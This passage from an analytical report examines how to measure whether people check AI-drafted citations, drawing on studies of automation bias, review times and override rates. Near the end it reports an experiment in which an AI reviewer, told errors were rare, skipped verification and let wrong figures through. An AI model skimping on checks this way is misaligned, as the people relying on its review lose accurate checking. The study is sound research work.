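The passage group's high false rejection rate probably has a simpler cause in how the search program chose its three paragraphs, which was by using the words of the answer. If the answer was a false statement about drones, the paragraphs would not mention drones, and the answer would rightly look unsupported. But a correct answer that summed up the whole article could also look unsupported, because its evidence was spread over more than three paragraphs. Irons and colleagues suggest that people tended to reject answers that looked unsupported.

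An analysis by type of answer fits that account. For the two short facts, location and technology, accuracy did not differ detectably between the groups. For the three answers that required a list or a summary, the full-text group was more accurate than the explanation group. It was probably more accurate than the passage group too, though that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.08). The explanation group's extra acceptances were also concentrated in these longer answers. The team had no firm prediction for this analysis and calls it exploratory. If the pattern is real, it is bad news for citation work, where the errors that take the most reading to catch are those where a source supports only a weaker claim.

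All these rates describe people who looked at the material. The team excluded an article from a participant's results if the participant spent less than 30 seconds on it or didn't open enough of the source material. Participants in the full-text group had to open the PDF, while those in the other two groups had to open the supporting text for at least four of the five answers. The team also replaced participants who lost two or more articles. These rules would have excluded anyone who accepted everything unread, so the rates for everyone who started the task were probably lower. The full-text group could meet the opening requirement with one click per article, so the remaining participants may have differed in diligence between groups despite random assignment.

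### Why 70% acceptance is a poor target

Irons and colleagues reason that people who relied on the AI appropriately would accept about 70% of the answers, because 70% were correct. By that standard, the full-text group relied on the AI almost exactly the right amount (it accepted 71.5%), the explanation group too much (86.5%), and the passage group too little (64.7%).

A participant could also reach a 70% acceptance rate by rejecting 30% of answers at random, or by rejecting 30 correct answers out of every 100 answers and accepting all the errors. The acceptance rate equals the share of correct answers whenever there are as many missed errors as false rejections, even if both numbers are large.

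The target can also rank groups in the wrong order. These are the mistakes each group would make on 100 answers, 30 of them wrong:

| | Full text | Passages | AI explanation | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 71.5 | 64.7 | 86.5 | 100 |
| Errors missed | 7.9 | 5.8 | 17.9 | 30 |
| Correct answers rejected | 6.4 | 11.1 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Cost, at 10 per missed error and 1 per false rejection | 85 | 69 | 180 | 300 |

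The passage group misses the target by more than five points, yet it lets through the fewest errors. If a missed error counts as more than about 2.2 false rejections, its weighted error total is lower than the full-text group's. A review team that wanted to protect a treatment guideline would therefore prefer the passage group, even though the target classifies it as under-relying. The difference between these two groups is small enough to be due to chance, but the problem with the target would remain even if it were. A 70% target makes sense only for someone who considers a missed error exactly as bad as a false rejection, and even then it doesn't distinguish good checking from guesswork.

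### Citations that reassure without being opened

Participants' average confidence was between 4.1 and 4.2 out of 5 in every group, so the people who missed about 60% of the errors felt as sure as those who missed about 20%. The explanation group also trusted the AI more than the other two groups did (5.4 out of 7, against 4.1 and 4.3), although all three judged answers from the same set. People who trusted the AI more accepted more of its answers (r = 0.57). But they filled in the trust questionnaire after the task, so accepting many answers may have led them to trust it more.

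A citation may have a similar effect before anyone opens it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 online participants asked ChatGPT ten of their own questions and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some saw answers without citations, and others saw answers with one or five numbered citations. Part of the citation group got links to web pages that a Google search had found for the answer, and the rest got links from other people's questions.

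Participants rated answers with citations 0.39 points higher than answers without them, after adjustment for age, education and similar factors. One citation raised ratings about as much as five. Random citations lowered the rating by 0.27 points compared with relevant ones, which leaves an answer with random citations about 0.13 points above an answer with none. Ding and colleagues conclude that citations increase trust even when they are random, but a difference of 0.13 points is weak support for that when individual ratings had a standard deviation of more than two. The analysis also treats some 3,000 ratings as independent, although each participant supplied ten of them, so the results look more certain than they are. The effect of relevant citations is three times as large and more likely to be real.

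The relevant links raised trust, even though some of them might have counted as wrong in a citation trial. ChatGPT wrote the answers first, and the search engine then found pages on the same subject. Nobody established that those pages supported the answers.

Participants rarely checked citations. Ding and colleagues counted a check when someone hovered the mouse over a citation number, which displayed the web address. Participants checked citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (10%), and 114 of the 197 people who saw citations never checked any. They gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they had checked. The address may have put them off, but Ding and colleagues favour the reverse explanation, that people check when they already have doubts. The data are consistent with both explanations. Discovering a random link did not detectably reduce trust in the answers that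 followed.

Peer reviewers surveyed by Fang and colleagues reported the opposite pattern, with the more trusting ones checking more citations. The conflict may not mean much, because Ding and colleagues recorded mouse hovers while Fang and colleagues asked reviewers to recall their own habits. Neither study provides a detection rate. Ding and colleagues did not grade the answers, so a participant who trusted a good answer without looking at its citation may have made no mistake.

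### Doctors with wrong advice

Professional training might protect people better. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI, and the first ten suggestions were correct.

| Radiologists | Correct grade when the suggestion was right | Correct grade when the suggestion was wrong |
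|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These percentages give f and a lower bound on d. When the suggestion was right, a radiologist could give a wrong grade only by rejecting it, so the false rejection rates (f) are 20%, 19% and 18%. When the suggestion was wrong, a radiologist had to reject it and then find the right grade. Some will have rejected it but chosen another wrong grade, so the detection rates (d) are at least 20%, 25% and 46%.

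The inexperienced radiologists may have been unable to tell good suggestions from bad, since they rejected 20% of the right ones and possibly not many more of the wrong ones. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* says the very experienced radiologists had more than 15 years' practice on average. They rejected about as many right suggestions as the inexperienced group but resisted wrong ones at least 46% of the time, so their d′ is at least 0.8. Experience seems to have made radiologists better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones without making them more inclined to reject suggestions in general. However, part of the difference could lie in the second step, because a novice who distrusts a suggestion is less likely to know the right grade.

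Every image came with a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how many the radiologists would have graded correctly alone. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compared readings with and without AI. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, interpreted 60 cases without AI and the same cases six weeks later with commercial software that marks suspicious areas. The software made these errors itself, but the team had chosen the cases so that it was wrong on 28 of the 60.

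On the 14 cancers that the software had missed, median sensitivity (the share of cancers a reader caught) fell from 71% without the software to 39% with it. Readers had missed 29% of these cancers in the first round, without the software, so it did not cause all of the misses. The drop of 32 points is close to the 29-point difference in the first experiment by Agudo and colleagues between people who judged a defendant before seeing a wrong AI assessment and those who judged after seeing it. A reviewer whose citation-checking tool passes an invented reference would be in much the same position as readers whose software missed a cancer, because in both cases the tool flags nothing.

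Readers unexpectedly did better with the software on 14 cases without cancer that it wrongly marked as suspicious. They correctly cleared 39% with the software, compared with 21% when working alone. The software may have made readers less willing to call any case suspicious, marked or not, which would explain both results. The round with AI always came second, so familiarity with the cases could also have contributed, and with ten readers the figures are rough.

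Medical advice from a language model is closer to an AI-drafted review, because it too is fluent text. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to work through six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and ordinary reference sources as they wished. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically.

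Three physicians scored the reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. The average score was 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, a difference of 18 points after adjustment.

These averages cover all six cases, including the three with good advice in both groups, so they understate the effect of the wrong advice. If the errors had no effect on the other three cases, the gap on the flawed cases was about twice as large. Physicians would then have named the right diagnosis in between 54% and 62% of the cases with planted errors. That is better than the radiologists did, but the physicians had reference books. They also did not have to consult the AI, so a physician who never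 opened a flawed recommendation would count as having resisted it.

The trial also used good advice as the comparison, so some of the 14 points may come from losing correct help and the rest from being misled. A third group without AI could have separated these effects. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial can't show whether the course helped, because every physician had taken it. The protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 enrolled participants, six more than the results cover.

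### Referees without AI

Journals tested reviewers with planted errors long before language models could generate citations. For the 1998 study *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers*, Godlee and two colleagues inserted eight errors into a paper that the *BMJ*, a leading medical journal, was about to publish, and sent it to 420 reviewers from the journal's database. The 221 reviewers who returned a report commented on an average of two errors (25%). None found more than five, and 16% found none.

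The study tested whether reviewers do better when they don't know who the authors are, or when they have to sign their reports. Neither made a detectable difference, and every group caught an average of between 1.7 and 2.1 errors. Some reviewers did not know they were in a study. The analysis pooled them with reviewers who knew but worked under the same conditions, and the combined average was 1.9.

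A second *BMJ* trial, which Schroter and colleagues published in 2008, had similar results with more material. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* says the journal sent 607 reviewers three reports of clinical trials, each with the authors' names removed and nine major errors added. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the weaknesses of peer review, each paper also had five minor errors and was examined by between 418 and 522 reviewers. On average, reviewers spotted between 2.58 and about 3 of the nine major errors, or roughly 29% to 33%.

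These scores, which average 2.58, have a standard deviation of 1.9 errors. If every reviewer had the same chance of catching each error, it would be about 1.4. The excess implies that some reviewers were consistently better than others, with an intraclass correlation of roughly 0.12. This estimate is useful for planning a citation trial and is close to the 0.1 in the earlier sample size calculation, though refereeing a clinical trial and checking citations may differ in this respect too.

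Haste doesn't seem to explain the low rates. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* summarises a trial of training for *BMJ* reviewers in which the average time per manuscript was nearly two hours, with or without training. The task itself is a more likely reason, because a referee gets a whole manuscript and has to work out where the problems are, whereas the participants at CSIRO had 15 short statements and a direct question about each. A referee may also notice an error without mentioning it, especially after finding another that is serious enough to reject the paper, so the *BMJ* rates are minimum estimates of what reviewers noticed. There are no false rejection rates to go with them, because nobody counted how often the reviewers objected to something that was sound.

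The errors, readers and questions differed between experiments, so the 40% catch rate with an AI's explanation can't be read as an improvement on the 25% to 33% without AI. Only comparisons within a single experiment isolate an effect, such as the 33-point gap between full text and explanations at CSIRO or the 32-point drop among the screening readers.

Professional evidence reviewers could fall almost anywhere in this range. They have a list of items and must decide on each, as the CSIRO participants did, which should help. But they also face long technical papers, as the referees did, and the decisive condition may be a single phrase in the methods section. They know the field better than members of the public and have more reason to care, although the very experienced radiologists still graded more than half of the images wrongly when the suggestion was wrong. For an item like the opioid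 claim, where the source is a click away and only the words "in hospital" are missing, neither the 81% of the CSIRO passage group nor the 25% of Godlee's referees is a safe guess, and a pilot with a dozen evidence reviewers would be a better guide.

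## What does review time show?

Review software can record when a citation appears on screen and when the reviewer accepts or rejects it. Review time is the interval between the two. Measuring it requires no answer key, so an organisation can study it without planting errors.

If a reviewer accepted a citation faster than anyone could have opened the source and read the relevant part, she didn't check it against the source in that time. Suppose she reviews 200 citations in 40 minutes, or 12 seconds each. Opening a source takes about 10 seconds, and reading a 150-word abstract takes about 38 at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute. At 48 seconds per check, she could have checked at most 50 citations, and only if she spent no time on the other 150. If she spent 3 seconds on each citation she didn't check, she had time for only 40 checks.

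The limit depends on the kind of check. The times for the first and last checks below are rough guesses.

| Check | Time for one | Most that fit into 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the title | 15 seconds | 160 |
| Open the source and read the abstract | 48 seconds | 50 |
| Find and read the passage in the full text | 3 minutes | 13 |

This reviewer could have caught most of the invented works in the draft, but she can't have compared more than about 13 claims with the full text.

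An experimenter judging a single decision needs to know the shortest time in which a careful person can make the check, because many real checks are faster than average. Suppose the quickest of a dozen pilot readers can open a source, read the abstract and answer a question about it in 20 seconds. A 12-second decision is still too fast to have included a check, but a 30-second decision might have included one. If the reviewer could keep up the 20-second pace, the maximum number of citations she could have checked in 40 minutes rises from 50 to 120.

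The argument also fails if she had already read the source, perhaps for another claim that cites it. And a fast decision can be right. A pain specialist who knows the 1980 letter could reject the opioid claim in five seconds without opening anything.

### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

Journalists have used seconds per decision as evidence of rubber-stamping at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. Citing internal documents, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's system, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), checks each bill against a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna covers the treatment, and sends mismatches to a company doctor. Former employees said that the doctors signed the denials in batches without seeing patients'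 records, and one former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took about 10 seconds.

In a press release, Cigna (2023) called this portrayal of PxDx inaccurate. According to Cigna, the software only matches codes and involves no artificial intelligence. The company says it uses the process for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, after the patient has been treated, and automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through it. Patients have sued over the denials, and in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) Cigna's lawyers called the allegation about the 1.2 seconds inaccurate. They said doctors could work efficiently because they relied on coverage policies that already reflected the medical evidence.

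The 1.2-second figure is an allegation, not a court finding. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) repeats it because a court at that stage generally has to assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true. The court allowed two of the three legal claims to continue for some of the plaintiffs. It also found that three of the six plaintiffs had never had a claim denied through PxDx. Under the timetable both sides proposed, they would still be filing arguments in December 2026 about whether the case can proceed as a class action.

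If the 1.2-second figure is right, Cigna's doctors can't have read the patients' files. Cigna's defence is partly that they only had to check the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim. But 1.2 seconds is barely enough to read two codes, so it still matters whether the figure is accurate. The times also don't show whether the denials were right, since an insurer may be entitled to refuse a claim its doctor never read. A review team that wants to use time as evidence should write down beforehand which check it expects reviewers to do, or it could end up in a similar argument about citations.

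### Why a long time proves little

A reviewer may spend four minutes on a citation because her phone rang, she was confused, or she was reading the wrong passage. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) describe several ways to spend time without learning whether a claim is sound. They watched 16 academic researchers, most of them doctoral students, think aloud while using chatbots on their own research tasks for half an hour.

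One participant asked a chatbot three times for sources and got fabricated references. Another reread the whole conversation to work out why the suggested papers were off topic. Several searched a paper for the chatbot's wording and found nothing, because the chatbot had rephrased the source or they had misremembered the phrase. Even opening the source didn't always help, and review time would have made one failed check look careful. In that case, a researcher opened a paper that a search tool had wrongly labelled a systematic review, believed the label, and discarded the paper because of it.

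A timer would also have missed some of the checking. Six of the 16 participants postponed verification until they needed the information for their own work, and participants often left the chatbot to check sources in Google Scholar or a digital library. If reviewers behave like this, the time to the first decision will make some of them look hastier than they are. The study didn't measure detection rates, and its sample is too small to show how common this behavior is.

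### Better uses of the times

The average is usually the least informative summary of review time. Suppose reviewers E and F each judge 100 citations and both average 30 seconds. E takes 30 seconds on every item, while F takes 5 seconds on 80 items and 130 seconds on the other 20. If a genuine check takes at least 20 seconds, E may have checked everything, but F checked at most 20 citations. The full distribution shows this difference, and the medians (30 and 5 seconds) strongly suggest it.

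Interruptions can also distort the average. One 40-minute phone call adds 24 seconds to the average over 100 items. *The Onset of Rapid-Guessing Behavior Over the Course of Testing Time*, a study of students taking a test, reduced extreme times to two standard deviations above the average for the question, but reporting the median is simpler.

A plot of review times in sequence could also reveal when a reviewer starts spending less time on checks. One participant in the study by Visani Scozzi and colleagues, for example, checked a quotation, found that it was genuine, and accepted the next two without checking.

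An experimenter who has planted errors can compare the time reviewers spend on the wrong and correct versions of the same claim. The comparison is clearest among acceptances, since a rejection may take longer only because the reviewer has to type a reason. If reviewers take longer to accept the wrong version, they may have noticed something and let it pass. If they accept both versions equally fast, they probably didn't notice the error.

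Timing only correct decisions can hide hasty mistakes. The CSIRO team did this in its comparison of full text, passages and explanations. Suppose reviewers who open the source of a wrong citation take 60 seconds and catch the error, while those who don't take 10 seconds and miss it. If 40% open the source, the average time on wrong citations is 30 seconds. The average for correct decisions is 60 seconds, and it would still be 60 if only 1% of reviewers opened the source. It's better to report separate times for the four outcomes: correct acceptances, correct rejections, missed errors and false rejections.

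### Thresholds for rapid guessing

Researchers in educational testing have long used response times to find answers that students gave without trying. Schnipke and Scrams described rapid guessing in 1997 among people running out of time in high-stakes exams. Wise and Kong found in 2005 that rapid guesses can occur throughout a test that has no consequences for the students. Rapid guesses are about as accurate as random answers.

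The usual method sets a time threshold for each question and counts any faster answer as a guess. A common rule of thumb is 3 seconds, though *Disengaged response behavior when the response button is blocked* notes that the right figure depends on how long the question takes to read. *Changes in the Speed–Ability Relation Through Different Treatments of Rapid Guessing* follows another approach, which sets the threshold at 10% of the average time on the question, up to a maximum of 10 seconds. This rule rarely counts a genuine answer as a guess, but it misses some guesses.

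A threshold set at 10% of the average review time would miss many reviewers who didn't read the source. If reviewers average 48 seconds per citation, the threshold is 4.8 seconds, so someone who spends 12 seconds on every item counts as engaged even though she can't have read the abstracts. If all the reviewers hurry and average 12 seconds, the threshold falls to 1.2 seconds. Rules like this can identify people who didn't read the claim, but to identify those who didn't read the source, the experimenter needs to know the minimum time that check takes.

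A threshold can also be based on accuracy. *How Do Test Takers Interact With Simulation-Based Tasks* describes plotting the share of right answers at each response time and looking for the point where it rises clearly above the level of guessing. Citation review has no fixed level of guessing, but a reviewer who isn't looking will reject wrong and correct citations about equally often. The threshold is therefore the time at which the detection rate d pulls away from the false rejection rate f. An invented trial might give these results:

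| Review time | Planted errors rejected (d) | Correct citations rejected (f) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 seconds | 6% | 5% |
| 10 to 30 seconds | 22% | 6% |
| 30 to 90 seconds | 71% | 7% |
| Over 90 seconds | 58% | 14% |

Reviewers who decided in under 10 seconds could barely tell wrong citations from correct ones. People linger over hard items, so the lower detection rate in the last row doesn't mean that extra time did harm. Careful reviewers may also be both slower and better, so giving a careless reviewer more time might help less than the table suggests. The analysis should therefore account for differences between reviewers and between items. It should also look at specialists separately. If their fast decisions have a d well above f, they are using what they know, and the threshold for them should be lower.

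Any time threshold will misclassify some decisions, because the times of guesses and genuine answers overlap. Holopainen, Metsämuuronen and colleagues (2026), in *Misclassification Produced by Rapid-Guessing Identification Methods and Their Suitability Under Various Conditions*, cite an earlier study in which methods misclassified between 8.0% and 16.4% of answers. In their own simulations, the most dependable of five methods fitted two overlapping bell curves to the logarithms of the times, one for guesses and one for genuine answers. The methods generally leaned towards classifying guesses as genuine. Reviewers may also make a partial effort, such as reading the abstract but skipping the passage that matters, and this is probably common in citation review. Thresholds are therefore safer for comparing groups than for concluding that an individual isn't doing her job.

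### Which sources did the reviewer open?

Software that supplies the sources can log which ones a reviewer opened, how long each was at the front of the screen, and which pages she reached. This log helps when review times are misleading. A reviewer may read 20 sources in separate tabs and then decide on all 20 citations in a minute. Her review times would suggest that she checked nothing, but the log would show the time she spent on each source. Other reviewers accept 50 citations with one click, so dividing the total time by 50 gives little information about any one citation. The total time since the batch appeared still limits how many checks they could have made, and the log can show which sources they consulted.

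Never opening a source is strong evidence that a reviewer didn't check it, unless she had another convenient way to read it. Opening a source is much weaker evidence that she read it, so the log should at least record whether she viewed the page with the relevant passage.

The available evidence on opening sources comes mostly from people using chatbots. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chat systems. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22% for hovering over references and 12% for clicking on them, yet participants' satisfaction with the systems mostly averaged above 4 out of 5. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer, so if the 12% is a share of references, participants opened about one source per answer, which is less careless than 12% sounds.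 The sample is tiny, cursor movements are an imperfect measure of attention, and professional reviewers have more reason to check.

### How much checking is worth its cost?

A short review time can also be a sensible choice. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gives a mathematical model of how long a person should spend checking an AI's draft. Applied to citations, it assumes that each one is wrong with probability q. If it is wrong, the chance of finding the fault within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find a fault that is there. A fault that the reviewer finds costs R minutes to repair, and one that she misses costs someone c minutes later. The expected total per citation, in minutes, is

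V + q·R·(1 − e^(−V/κ)) + q·c·e^(−V/κ)

More checking pays as long as an extra minute saves more than a minute of later work. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best checking time:

V = κ·ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R)

If the error rate is below q†, checking takes more time than it saves, so the best V is zero. Suppose a fault takes 1 minute to find on average and 10 minutes to repair, and a missed one wastes 210 minutes. Then q† is 1/200, or 0.5%. The reviewer should spend 3 minutes on each citation if 10% are wrong, and 42 seconds if 1% are wrong.

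Over-trust shortens checking because a reviewer who expects few errors sees less to gain from another minute. Suppose 20 of 200 citations are wrong, and one reviewer knows this while another believes that only 1% are wrong. On average, the model gives these results:

| | Knows that 10% are wrong | Believes that 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Checking time per citation | 3 minutes | 42 seconds |
| Wrong citations missed, out of 20 | 1 | 10 |
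| Reviewer's time, including repairs | 13.2 hours | 4.0 hours |
| Later cost of missed errors | 3.5 hours | 35.0 hours |
| Total | 16.7 hours | 39.0 hours |

The over-trusting reviewer appears to save 9 hours, but the project loses 22 hours. A reviewer who expects ten times too many errors wastes 1.4 minutes per citation, compared with 6.7 for one who expects ten times too few.

These figures depend on the assumed curve for finding faults, but Lijo proves that over-trust never lengthens checking or reduces missed errors, whatever the curve. The model also does not account for the point at which a citation check is finished. Once the reviewer has read and understood the right passage, spending more time achieves nothing.

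Review time alone therefore can't show that a reviewer relies too much on the AI. On these figures, a reviewer is right to skip the check if fewer than one citation in 200 is wrong, but she needs evidence that the rate is that low. To be 95% confident of that, someone would have to audit about 600 citations from the same kind of task and find no errors.

Lijo tested the effect of over-trust on AI reviewers, not on people. An AI model checked short financial briefs and could look up the original figures one line at a time. In one experiment, 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When told the true rate, the model looked up at least one line in all 40 reviews and let no errors through. When told the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs.

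The formula for V implies that checking should increase gradually with the error rate. But in a separate experiment with truthful rates, the reviewer looked up either every line or none in 96% of reviews. The instructions also stated the penalty for each lookup and each missed error, which human reviewers rarely know. In the experiment on over-trust, the AI missed the wrong figure only when it had not looked up a line that exposed it. People can also misread a source they have opened, as the researcher with the mislabelled paper did.

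## What does a reversal rate show?

A team that never plants errors can still count three kinds of correction: citations a reviewer rejected, acceptances the reviewer later withdrew, and mistakes someone else found afterwards. These measures often share a name, but they need separate ones because their rates have different denominators. *Adoption Telemetry*, a 2026 paper on measuring how companies use AI, describes the override rate as the proportion of AI recommendations that a team "reverses", which could cover all three.

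| Rate | What to count | What to divide by |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Citations that the reviewer rejects or changes at first review | All the citations she judged |
| Change-of-mind rate | Acceptances that the same reviewer withdraws within a set period | All her acceptances |
| Later reversal rate | Acceptances that another reviewer, an audit or an appeal withdraws | The acceptances that somebody re-examined |

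Suppose a reviewer judges 200 citations and rejects 24 (12%). Over the next week she withdraws 4 of her 176 acceptances (2.3%). A co-author then re-examines 40 of the remaining 172 and reverses 4 (10%). Dividing the co-author's 4 reversals by all 172 acceptances would give 2.3% instead of 10%, because it would treat as sound the 132 citations that the co-author did not re-examine.

Visani Scozzi and colleagues watched 16 researchers, six of whom put off verification until they needed the information. For people who work like that, a withdrawal may result from their first real check rather than from second thoughts.

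Calculating any of these rates requires linking a later human action to the earlier AI output, and *Adoption Telemetry* warns that working systems often don't record that link. To record it, review software would have to give each citation item a permanent number and log each decision, who made it and when.

### The same override rate, with and without reading

If 10% of the citations in a draft are wrong, a perfect reviewer has a reversal rate of 10%. So does someone who rejects a random tenth of the citations without reading them. In a draft with 200 citations, the perfect reviewer removes all 20 errors, while the other removes about 2 errors and 18 sound citations.

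Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied American bail decisions in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. When judges overrode an algorithm's recommendation, 90% of them did worse than the algorithm, and most chose their overrides no better than at random. The other 10% did better. A court could not have identified that 10% from override rates alone. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) likewise cautions that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends reading individual cases alongside the numbers.

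Hospitals have long had this problem with prescribing software, which warns doctors about doses, allergies and drug interactions. Doctors dismiss most of the warnings. In *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*, Nanji, Seger and colleagues (2017) examined three years of warnings at a 793-bed teaching hospital. According to Becker's Hospital Review, doctors overrode 73.3% of them, and about 60% of the overrides were appropriate. That share varied widely by type of warning. When the software suggested a different drug because of the patient's kidneys, only 2.2% of the overrides were appropriate.

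Judging only the overrides doesn't show whether doctors were right to accept the other warnings. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, judged both the overrides and the acceptances. They took 382 warnings from the emergency department of a Seoul hospital. According to the software's log, doctors had overridden 200 and accepted 182. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse read the patients' records and decided that only 28 of the warnings were clinically relevant.

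The log was misleading. When a doctor cancelled an order after a warning, the log counted the warning as accepted, but in many cases the patient received the identical prescription within 48 hours. Park and colleagues counted these cases as overrides. The first row of the table comes from the log, and the second includes the repeated orders.

| | Relevant warnings overridden, out of 28 | Irrelevant warnings overridden, out of 354 |
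|---|---|---|
| According to the log | 14 (50%) | 186 (53%) |
| Including repeated orders | 15 (54%) | 340 (96%) |

Doctors seem to have been unable to tell relevant warnings from irrelevant ones when only the log is considered, but much better at it when the repeated orders are included. Assuming doctors reversed none of the overrides in the log, they reversed 154 of their 168 acceptances of irrelevant warnings and only 1 of their 14 acceptances of relevant ones. In this case, the reversals were far more informative than the first decisions.

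This evidence calls for caution, though, because the panel counted a warning as relevant only if it had helped the doctor. A repeated order could therefore itself count against the warning. Some repeated orders may also have followed a new test result or come from a different doctor. The panel members agreed only moderately about which warnings were relevant (0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement) and less about whether the doctor had responded well (0.28).

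The final override rate of 93% does not show whether the doctors were reckless or careful. The panel considered 340 of the 355 overrides justified, a much larger share than in the American hospital, where the override rate was lower. (The two studies used different criteria, and Park and colleagues deliberately chose warnings that doctors often override.) But the panel judged 92.4% of all the doctors' responses appropriate, and a doctor who dismissed every warning unread would have responded appropriately to 92.7%. Only 28 warnings mattered, so ignoring 15 of them barely lowered the doctors' score.

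### A software fault that planted the errors

Occasionally a system malfunctions in a way that creates known errors, and its users' decisions can then be studied as in a planted-error trial. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found such a case at the child-welfare hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. From August 2016, a program gave them a risk score from 1 to 20 for each case, based on the family's administrative records. It also marked the highest-risk cases as mandatory investigations, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop one.

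A fault sometimes made the program read items in a family's history as zero and display the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores, so they knew both the scores the workers had seen and the correct ones.

Workers investigated 66% of the cases marked as mandatory and overrode the mark on the other 34%. That override rate alone could result from good judgement or stubbornness. But workers overrode 43% of the marks that the program had made by mistake, so they were at least somewhat more likely to override a mark when it was wrong. They did better with scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with around 30% of the others.

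The total number of investigations would not have revealed that workers changed which cases they investigated after the program arrived. They investigated about 45% of cases both before and after, probably because the agency investigates as many as it has staff for. But among the cases that the program would correctly have marked as mandatory, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

A corrected score is still only a prediction, so a worker who departed from it wasn't necessarily wrong. After investigation, social workers took on more than half of the families whose displayed scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in the same band of displayed scores. This supports the workers' choices, but the comparison leaves out the families they decided not to investigate.

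It's also unclear whether the workers noticed anything wrong with the scores. They could hear the call and look up the correct records, and they had learned the job before the program existed, so they may simply have relied on what they knew. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this access and experience probably helped, but a study of past decisions can't isolate the cause. A citation reviewer with the full text open is in a similar position, unlike one who sees only the AI's summary of a source.

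A review team could learn from its own software faults in the same way. If a lookup tool wrongly marks some references as verified for a week, the team can compare how often reviewers accepted those references with how often they accepted wrong references that had no mark. The team would need a record of what reviewers saw, because the database may later show only the corrected status.

### Re-reviewing A's and B's acceptances

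A later reviewer's mistakes have a large effect on the reversal rate. Reviewers A and B judged the same 200 citations, 20 of them wrong. A accepted 176, including 5 wrong ones, and B accepted 190, including 12 wrong ones. Suppose a second reviewer checks every citation they accepted and rejects 75% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones. The table gives the expected numbers, with two imaginary first reviewers for comparison.

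| First reviewer | Citations accepted | Wrong ones among them | Errors the second reviewer catches | Sound citations she reverses | Reversal rate | Share of reversals that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 180 | 0 | 0 | 9.0 | 5.0% | 100% |
| A | 176 | 5 | 3.8 | 8.6 | 7.0% | 70% |
| B | 190 | 12 | 9.0 | 8.9 | 9.4% | 50% |
| Accepts everything | 200 | 20 | 15.0 | 9.0 | 12.0% | 38% |

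Wrong citations are 2.2 times as common among B's acceptances as among A's, but B's reversal rate is only 1.3 times as high. Much of this discrepancy arises because the second reviewer wrongly rejects some correct citations, which adds about 5 percentage points to every first reviewer's rate. Even a perfect first reviewer would have 5% of her acceptances reversed, all by mistake. The counts are also small, at about 12 reversals for A and 18 for B, so B could easily have had as few reversals as A, or fewer, by chance.

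The reversal rate also depends on who does the second review. If a more lenient colleague, with a detection rate of 40% and a false rejection rate of 1.1%, re-reviewed B's acceptances, B's reversal rate would be 3.6%. That is about half of A's 7.0% under the stricter colleague, so a manager comparing the two rates would probably conclude, wrongly, that B is the better reviewer.

These figures assume that the second reviewer finds the leftover errors as easily as any others. Those errors may be harder to find, because the first reviewer has already removed the obvious ones. If the second reviewer catches only 40% of what A missed, A's reversal rate falls to 6.0% and about 81% of the reversals are mistaken. Errors that both reviewers miss never appear in the count of reversals.

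If the second reviewer's own d and f are known, for example from planted errors in her batch, the share of the first reviewer's acceptances that are wrong can be estimated:

share wrong = (reversal rate − f) / (d − f)

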